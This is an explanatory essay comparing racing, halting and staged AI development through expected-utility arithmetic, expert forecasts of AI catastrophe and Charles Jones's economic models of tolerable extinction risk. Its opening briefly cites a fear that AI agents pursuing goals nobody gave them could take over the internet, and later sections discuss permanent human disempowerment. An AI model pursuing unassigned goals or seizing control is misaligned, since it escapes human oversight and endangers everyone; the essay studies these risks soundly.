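# Choosing an AI development strategy when experts expect both utopian and catastrophic outcomes

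## The choice and the ideas needed to discuss it

An AI development strategy is a plan for how fast to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) and on what conditions, if any, to stop. Companies make such plans, governments make them through law and funding, and one can also ask what humanity as a whole ought to do. The choice is hard partly because many people close to the technology think it could turn out either very well or very badly. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In the same essay, he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents pursuing goals nobody gave them could take over the entire internet. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warns investors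 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

### Racing, halting and developing in stages

Racing means building as fast as money and engineering allow, with safety work fitted around the schedule. Its most prominent advocate in 2026 is President Trump, who told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that people calling for restraint were bringing up things that "won't happen" (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). The argument for racing relies heavily on competition with China. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, puts the American lead at six to nine months and thinks the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). Racing can still include safety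 measures. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, though Basu says its terms amount to pressing ahead while the companies police themselves.

Halting means stopping work on more capable systems, either permanently or until some condition is met. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, described in Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), would do some of each. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, and would pause the most advanced work below that level until a new federal department had written safety rules. In a Senate speech that Giella covered in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026), Sanders said the experts' fears might be misplaced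 but that he would "rather be safe than sorry".

Staged development means building more capable AI in steps, taking each step only if there is evidence of safety from the last. Amodei argues for a version he calls pacing, in which companies keep training but take the time to make each system safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with a more modest request, 1,171 employees of AI companies call on the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that any deliberate slowing would need.

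The three overlap more than their names suggest. A staged plan can still be a race if the tests between stages are easy to pass. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports much of the legislation Amodei wants, points out that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence while it tries to raise the industry's standards. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the safety standard Anthropic is racing towards "woefully inadequate".

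The effect of halting AI development also depends on who halts. If all of humanity halted, the world would carry on more or less as it is, but if only one company halted, its rivals would likely continue the race. The employees' statement describes pressure on both companies and countries not to slow down alone. This difference explains part of the disagreement between Sacks and Sanders. Sacks is comparing an American lead with a Chinese one, while Sanders seems to be comparing advanced AI with a world without it, so they could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do.

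### Expected value and expected utility

The usual way to compare risky options is by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50, the average payout over a long run of flips. That figure can be compared directly with, say, a guaranteed $40.

Measuring outcomes in dollars gives strange results when the stakes are large. Suppose AI would either multiply everyone's income by a hundred or kill everyone, and death counts as an income of zero. Expected income is then higher with the gamble than without it as long as the chance of death is below 99%. Yet hardly anyone would take that gamble, because a hundred times the income does not make a life a hundred times better.

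Expected utility fixes this by measuring outcomes on a different scale, called utility, on which extra wealth or extra years of life can count for less as they accumulate. Outcomes are still weighted by their probability. If a hundredfold income makes life only twice as good, the gamble is worth taking only below a 50% chance of death, rather than the 99% found on the earlier scale. Economists often use a single number, the risk-aversion coefficient, to describe how fast the value of extra income falls.

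### A worked example

Income can be left out altogether. Give human extinction a score of 0, a very good future with advanced AI a score of 100, and the present, continued indefinitely, a score of 10. Racing leads to one of the first two outcomes, with a probability p of extinction. Halting keeps the present for certain, which is generous to halting, since the present has dangers of its own. The expected score of racing is then

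(1 − p) × 100 + p × 0 = 100 × (1 − p),

and the score of halting is 10. Racing comes out ahead whenever p is below 90%. A government that accepted these numbers ought to race even at an 89% chance of killing everybody.

Now change one number and give the present a score of 90. Racing beats halting only if 100 × (1 − p) is greater than 90, so the highest acceptable chance of extinction falls to 10%. In general, if G is the score of the good future, S the score of the present and E the score of extinction, the acceptable-risk cutoff is

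p* = (G − S) / (G − E).

The cutoff depends only on where the present falls between extinction and the very good future, so adding 50 to every score or multiplying every score by a thousand doesn't change it. Someone who changes that placement can move the cutoff from 90% to 10% without making an arithmetic error or learning anything about AI.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility its modern foundation in the 1940s, offered a procedure for scoring an outcome such as the present: find the gamble that a person considers exactly as good. Under that procedure, scoring the present at 90 means being indifferent between keeping it and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of the very good future. The calculation therefore returns the 10% cutoff that the person already assumed in choosing the score. It can still reveal inconsistent preferences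 and extend simple judgements to complicated choices. But it can help an undecided person decide how much risk to accept only if the scores come from somewhere else, such as incomes or years of life, and then someone has to defend that way of measuring.

In his second essay, Amodei objects to the other input, a fixed probability of disaster p, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a fair objection to a table with only two options, but a weaker one to expected value, since one can add a third option that has a lower p but loses some value to delay. It is hard to find out how much lower p would be. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, would greatly reduce the danger, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

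### Two peaks and heavy tails

The distribution of outcomes in the worked example has two peaks, with much of the probability on very good and very bad results and little in between. Cappelletti quotes a plain statement of this view from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the Sanders–Casar bill, who said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". With even odds on 0 and 100, the expected score is 50, but a middling world with that score has almost no chance of coming about. This makes the average a poor forecast but not a wrong basis for choice, as with the $50 coin flip, although extinction can't be repeated until the results even out.

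In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes become rare so slowly that they can dominate the average or leave it without a finite value. For example, a hazard might cause 2 units of damage with probability one half, 4 units with probability one quarter, 8 units with probability one eighth, and so on without end. Each outcome adds exactly 1 to the expected damage (2 × ½, 4 × ¼, 8 × ⅛), so the expected damage is infinite, even though the damage is usually small. If the probability instead fell to a quarter of its previous value each time the damage doubled, the expected damage would be finite. Whether the average is finite therefore depends on how fast the probabilities shrink far out in the tail, where there are almost no observations to go by.

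These two shapes cause different problems. With two peaks on a scale from 0 to 100, the expected value always exists and is easy to compute, but people disagree about how much probability belongs on each peak and where the present sits between them. With a sufficiently heavy tail, the expected value may not exist, or may depend almost entirely on events too rare for anyone to have measured. More evidence about ordinary outcomes won't help much then, so the analyst has to put a limit on the scale or use a rule other than expected value.

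AI could present both problems at once. If one counts extinction as a finite loss, there is a limit to how bad the outcomes can be. The good outcomes may have no such limit, for instance if one counts every person who might live in the distant future. A very small chance of an enormous future can then outweigh everything else in the sum. However, the fact that experts expect extremes does not by itself imply a heavy tail.

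### Deep uncertainty, robustness and satisficing

Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the probabilities, the model linking actions to results, or the value of the results. The AI debate involves all three. On probabilities, Trump says the feared events won't happen. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said in a statement backing the Sanders–Casar bill that the current path most likely ends in existential catastrophe. On the model, Amodei thinks slowing down increases safety, while Sacks thinks tight regulation could give China the lead. On values, people can rate the present at 10 or at 90.

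Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, thinks that forecasting is the wrong place to begin under such conditions. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), he argues that methods built on predictions can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. Analysts using robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, start with the options and look for the conditions under which each one fails, rather than first settling the probabilities and then ranking the options. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), Lempert describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

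A robust strategy does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures. Requiring only acceptable results is a form of satisficing, which means choosing an option that meets a stated minimum standard instead of the one with the highest score. To show how this differs from maximising expected value, we can add a staged option to the worked example, again with invented figures. It halves the chance of extinction but lowers the score of the good future from 100 to 80, because people die of curable diseases during the delay. The expected scores are then as follows.

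| Chance of extinction under racing | Score of the present | Race | Halt | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 10 | 76 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 90 | 76 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 50% | 90 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

Staged development is the best option in only one row, the third. Someone who gave the four rows equal weight would race, since racing averages 70 against 68 for staging and 50 for halting. Someone who wanted at least 60 in every row would develop in stages, because nothing else passes, and would give up two points of average score for it. (Other rules for reading such a table look only at an option's worst result, or at its largest shortfall from the best result available.)

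The example favors the staged option. If the stages do not reduce the risk, perhaps because a less careful rival finishes first, the scores in the last column drop to 72 and 40, and racing is better in every row. The result also depends heavily on the minimum standard, since racing would also pass if it were 50 and no option would pass if it were 61. The satisficer did not have to say how likely each row was, but did have to decide which rows belonged in the table, how well staging works and what minimum score to accept.

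Robust methods are most useful when uncertainty is deep and there are many options to choose among or combine. When the probabilities are well known, ordinary expected utility is often the better tool, and when there are only two or three fixed choices, there may be no robust strategy to find. Racing, halting and staging development are only three options, although staged development can vary greatly in what it tests for and what happens after a failed test.

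The question is whether expected value fails as a way of choosing an AI strategy, or works correctly but depends on inputs nobody can supply. If the method fails, the calculation should break down at some point, as it does when the average has no finite value. If the inputs are the problem, a new rule is an improvement only if it doesn't need them, or if it needs others that people can more easily find or agree on. Water and flood planners have used alternatives to expected value for real decisions that depended on climates and populations they could not forecast, and their experience gives some evidence of whether these alternatives do better.

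## What experts expect from advanced AI

Calculating the expected value of developing AI requires a probability of catastrophe and an estimate of how good the alternative would be. The most useful recent source for both is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has been surveyed regularly since June 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict things. In early summer 2026, the institute asked the panel about the harms of advanced AI and, within weeks, about the benefits.

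### The panel and its forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at the leading AI companies. The researchers looked for people a policymaker would be likely to consult. They also survey members of the public and "superforecasters", people who ranked among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

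The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the wave on harms, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. A catastrophe here means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. At today's population that is over 800 million deaths, though still far from extinction. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the wave on benefits, which ran from 16 June to 7 July. For most questions, the panelists gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

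| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 | 95 |

The median expert considers an AI catastrophe this century about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow.

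Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because faster progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. That question also matters for staged development, because a plan to stop after bad news works only if the news comes early enough and somebody acts on it. The panel does expect smaller disasters, with the median expert giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

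Each figure in the table assumes a speed of progress, so none of them is the panel's overall estimate of the danger. The chance of catastrophe by 2100 presumably falls between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely rapid progress is. In 2025 the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would describe progress as rapid when they looked back in 2030. The institute's report originally mistakenly presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal points out that predicting how many people will give an answer differs from predicting that the answer is true, and that many panelists probably confused the two as well. The institute corrected its text but defended asking about the panel's future verdict because it can score those forecasts in 2030, even if people still disagree about how fast progress was.

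### Whether the good outcome is a utopia

The panel expects rapid progress to bring large benefits, though well short of utopia. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, up from about 2% a year over the past two decades. At 5%, an economy doubles in about 14 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Emerging and developing economies would grow at close to 6%, roughly their average rate in the 2000s. US life expectancy, now 79, would reach 95 by the end of the century. Some panelists cited Monaco and San Marino as examples of how much higher American life expectancy could go.

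Amodei's hope that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years is much more ambitious than the panel's forecast. The median forecast is that three infectious diseases will still kill half a million people in 2050, in a world that has had superhuman AI for two decades. Many panelists blamed these deaths on poverty and weak health systems, and doubted that newly discovered treatments would prevent many of them in the near term.

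The panelists were even less hopeful about happiness. In 2025, people around the world rated their lives an average of 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most median forecasts for 2040 are around 5.5 or 5.6, whatever the speed of AI progress. Some expected a narrow group to keep most of the new wealth, and some worried about a "crisis in human purpose".

However, medians are a poor guide to extreme outcomes. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will grow by at least 10% in 2050, a rate that would double their output every seven years. The forecast chance of catastrophe by 2100 is also one in ten. A person who thinks civilisation has a 10% chance of collapsing can still give a median forecast of 95 years for life expectancy, because the median stays nearly the same however bad the worst tenth of outcomes is.

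The maximum acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on the measure used. If extinction counts as 0 and slow progress represents the status quo, a gain in life satisfaction from 5.5 to 5.6 would justify an extinction risk of less than 2%. The gain in life expectancy would justify about 10%, and fifty years of growth at 5% instead of 2% would justify 77%.

### Higher and lower estimates

People who work on AI safety give higher estimates. Fifty-nine leaders and thinkers in the field answered a survey in February 2026, ahead of a summit on existential security, and agreed to share their responses. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. This outcome differs from the panel's catastrophe because humanity could lose control of its future without anybody dying. One respondent put extinction below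 10% but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility. Most people join this field because they already think the risk is high, so the survey is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

A looser definition of catastrophe can also raise the estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if the world carries on as usual. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses counted as a catastrophe, so a bad enough cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone.

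*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the best-known survey, though it is now three years old. In October 2023, it collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Respondents imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave 10% to the best outcome and 5% to the worst. About two-thirds (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

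AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in the organisation's *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon", but they do not seem to have appeared. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. Opinion may have shifted a good deal since 2023, when 35% of the researchers said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

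### One uncertain person or a divided group

"Experts expect both utopia and catastrophe" can describe two different situations. In one, ten experts each think AI has a 50% chance of going extremely well and a 50% chance of going extremely badly. In the other, five are certain it will go well and five are certain it will go badly. The average forecast is the same, but the first group would want more evidence before deciding, and the second would see little point in waiting. In the second group, five would race to build AI, five would halt development, and all ten would think a plan based on the average forecast was wrong.

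The total variation in a group's forecasts is the sum of how unsure each person is, on average, and how much people disagree with each other. Murphy and colleagues calculated both for the panel's first three waves, in 2025, using all the questions on which the experts could give a range. Individual uncertainty made up 49% of the variation and disagreement 51%. These questions covered matters such as electricity use and working hours, so the split could be different for catastrophes.

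The 2023 survey allows a similar calculation for extinction. In one version of the question, 1,321 researchers gave the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their mean answer was 16.2%, and Kauk reports a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. When someone gives an event a probability p, their own uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The disagreement between people is 0.23², or about 0.053, and the total variation is 0.162 × (1 − 0.162), or about 0.136. Disagreement therefore accounts for 39% of the variation, and uncertainty within individuals accounts for the other 61%.

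Experts are divided, and most of them are also unsure. By Kauk's count, the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Only a few people are confident on opposite sides, such as the two groups in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, whose median estimates were 20% and 0.12%.

It is less clear how many individual researchers consider both extremes more likely than the outcomes in between. In the 2023 survey, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, but that figure would include someone who put 1% on each. The median probability was 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones, so the typical researcher seems to have put most of the probability on something in between. A study by Bao and colleagues gives more support to the idea that many researchers take both extremes seriously. It found that 40.9% of 2,352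 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public (cited in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). However, high risk in that study need not mean extinction.

The 2026 panel also doesn't show whether the experts who fear a catastrophe are the same people who expect 10% growth, because the institute's summaries give the medians for harms and benefits separately.

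### Criticisms of the surveys

Many AI researchers object to how these surveys frame their questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required him to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

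Grace and colleagues tested whether wording affected the estimates by asking about extremely bad outcomes in four different ways. The median was always 5% or 10%. The four versions were quite similar, however, and framing can have much larger effects. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, members of the public gave estimates of AI risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike. AI Impacts replies that this extraordinary result has turned up only once, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the other researchers. This suggests that the 5% isn't just a careless way of writing "very unlikely", though it may still be inaccurate.

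O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking AI researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In mid-2024 they instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use, misuse and misinformation, and only 3% named existential risk. This result doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, since a person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

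Another common complaint is that worried people are more likely to respond. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the 2023 survey, and some critics distrust it because it was partly funded by groups linked to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. One of those funders, Open Philanthropy, also supports the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Self-selection can distort such results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk was asked a version of the same question before the talks, the median answer was in the 40–60% range.

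Selection bias probably doesn't explain the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to respond, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Most importantly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of superhuman AI had the same median of 5% as everyone else, and they are unlikely to have signed up because they were afraid of extinction. The response rate also compares well with that of O'Donovan and colleagues, who invited 99,516 researchers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4%. Selection may well have affected the average, which depends more on the highest answers.

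The hardest criticism of these surveys to answer is that nobody has a track record on questions like these. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting. Superforecasters have a good record, but only on questions that resolved within a few years. Grace replies that decisions about AI rest on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a good reason to run the surveys but a weak reason to rely on the difference between estimates of 5% and 10%.

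Researchers can check whether the same people are right about shorter-term questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this as a possible advantage of surveying a fixed panel repeatedly, since it may show which experts revise their views well as evidence comes in. So far the panel seems to have been too cautious about mathematics. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. That forecast covered the benchmark's three easier tiers. AI has since made rapid gains even on the fourth and hardest tier, years before 2030.

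In a separate survey about AI progress in 2025, participants' forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, the experts on its panel shifted somewhat towards a larger impact, though most individual answers changed little.

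If the panel is underestimating the speed of progress more generally, the rapid-progress forecasts deserve more weight than the experts gave them in 2025. That would raise both the expected benefits and the expected danger. But neither that underestimation nor success at predicting benchmark scores would show whether 10% is the right chance of catastrophe when progress is rapid.

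## Jones's model of economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses two models to calculate a cutoff for acceptable risk. He scores the possible outcomes using economic growth, death rates and the value that US policymakers put on a life. In the first model, society decides how long to run a dangerous AI. In the second, it decides once whether to adopt one.

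### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, and each year of running it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors then consume c every year.

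Write u(c) for the utility of living one year at consumption c, and count death as zero. Society should choose the T that maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The number of people and the weight given to future years multiply this whole expression, so they make no difference to the best T.

An extra year of AI brings a probability δ of losing u(c), which is a cost of δ × u(c). It also adds g × c to consumption. Each extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c), the marginal utility, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). Society should keep AI running while the gain exceeds the cost and stop when the two are equal, which happens when

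u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for the US today, because a typical value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. If growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, g/δ is 10, so AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

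### How γ puts a ceiling on utility

The speed of that rise depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, γ. Jones uses a standard utility function in economics,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

which becomes u(c) = ū + log c when γ is 1. The constant ū determines how much better life is than death, and Jones sets it so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today.

If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, then ū is 7 and the function simplifies to u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Today's utility is 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9, but no amount of consumption raises it to 7. Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1, because the amount subtracted from ū shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. When γ is 1, there is no ceiling, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.7.

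With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, AI should stop once the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. When γ is 1, this value is 6 + log c, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, so AI should run for four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. When γ is 3, it should run for about two and a half years, with a 2% chance.

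If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society shouldn't run AI at all for any of these values of γ. Jones says that his figures of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and the first model is very sensitive to them. With γ at 1, AI should run for 40 years at a yearly risk of 1%, for less than seven years at 1.5%, and not at all above 1.67%. No survey of experts is nearly precise enough to distinguish between those figures.

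Jones points out that poorer people should be willing to accept more risk from AI. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2%, the average American should refuse to run AI. For someone who consumes half as much, a year of life is worth only two and a half years of consumption, so that person should want to run AI for about five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction. Most of humanity consumes less than the average American, so a calculation based on American lives may be too cautious for most of the people it affects.

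### Whether to adopt AI at all

The second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time chance, δ, that AI kills everyone when society adopts it. People are born and die, and society adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year, giving later years less weight. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. AI raises growth to 10% and may also halve mortality, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years.

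Let U be the total utility of the future. Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), so the acceptable-risk cutoff is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

This is the earlier cutoff formula with extinction scored at zero.

For example, suppose γ = 2 and mortality does not change. In Jones's baseline, the weight on future years falls by 2% a year, so the future would be worth 7/0.02 = 350 if everyone always had the maximum utility of 7. Actual utility falls short of that maximum by 1/c, which shrinks as people get richer. The total shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with it. The two futures are therefore worth 325 and 341.7, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

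| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The infinite-consumption columns represent a "singularity", in which AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich. If γ is 2 or 3, this is hardly better than 10% growth, because 10% growth already takes people close to the ceiling. Jones told Stanford GSB (2024), his business school's magazine, that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity".

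If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption gives infinite utility, so society should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1. A better estimate of the risk would not fix the calculation in this case.

When γ is 2 or 3, halving mortality raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk far more than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change life expectancy. The value of extra years of life also isn't capped in the way the value of extra consumption is. Even if extra consumption were worth nothing, halving mortality would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

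### The expert panel's forecasts in Jones's model

If the 10% chance of catastrophe that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives for rapid progress were a 10% chance of extinction, Jones's table would support adopting AI when γ is close to 1. When γ is 2 or 3, it would support refusing AI that brings only growth but adopting AI that also halves mortality. Economists commonly use both logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and higher values of γ, and nobody knows how much AI will lengthen lives, so people with defensible assumptions can reach opposite conclusions from the same forecast.

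However, the catastrophe the panel forecast could kill as little as a tenth of humanity. People in Jones's models care only about their total chance of dying, so a 10% chance of an event that kills one person in ten is about as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. The panel's forecast is therefore equivalent to an extinction risk between 1% and 10%. At 1%, society should adopt AI in every cell of the table.

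The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expects much smaller benefits than Jones assumes, with 5% growth instead of 10% and ten extra years of life instead of a hundred. If growth stays at 5% permanently and the other inputs are unchanged, Jones's formula gives cutoffs of 22%, 8.9% and 7.0% for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3. A 10% extinction risk is then slightly too high at γ = 2. But the panel gives a 2% chance of catastrophe with slow progress, and treating that as an extinction risk too raises the cutoff to 10.7%. That makes 10% acceptable, but the margin is too small to decide whether to build advanced AI.

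### A much lower estimate of the tolerable risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far stricter answer. They calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction that society should tolerate in exchange for 30% growth after AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, this cutoff is 0.28%. It rises to 45% with a coefficient of 1 and falls to about one in 87,000 with a coefficient of 2.

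They assume three times as much growth as Jones, but their cutoff at 1.5 is lower than any of his because their model assigns such high utility to present-day life. Utility in the model is zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If average consumption is $40,000 a year, this would mean that a person could survive on less than a dollar a year. People today would then already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so AI could add at most the remaining 0.5%.

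A year of life in this model is worth roughly 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's. At American incomes, that is about $17 million, far more than governments or individuals spend to save a year of life. Using Jones's value of life and keeping the rest of this model's baseline raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence that a 1% risk would be too high.

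Growiec and Prettner point out that Jones treats extinction as something that happens at adoption or not at all, although an AI that starts out safe could become dangerous later. In their baseline, AI that was certain to cause extinction eventually would be worth building only if humanity had at least 196 years first, or 63 years with Jones's value of life. They also warn that the risk-aversion coefficient comes largely from studies of how individuals save and take ordinary risks, and that it is unclear whether the same value should be used for humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

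### Safety research and waiting

In both of Jones's models, society can't do anything to make AI safer. Jones acknowledges this obvious objection in his conclusion, where he writes that investment in safety may lower the risk and that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered. His calculations apply once further reductions are no longer possible. On this reading, the cutoff determines when to take the last step of a staged plan, and a risk above the cutoff today is not an argument for a permanent halt.

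In Jones's second model, with γ = 2, postponing AI by a year reduces the value of the future with AI by at most about 0.2%, or 0.65% if AI would halve mortality. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points in the first case or 0.65 in the second. This calculation leaves out rivals, who might use the year to build something more dangerous.

Jones took up safety spending in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). He starts from the same $10 million value of a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000, which is more than annual American GDP per person. How much to spend also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk.

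In the model's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, and safety work can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation puts no value on future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

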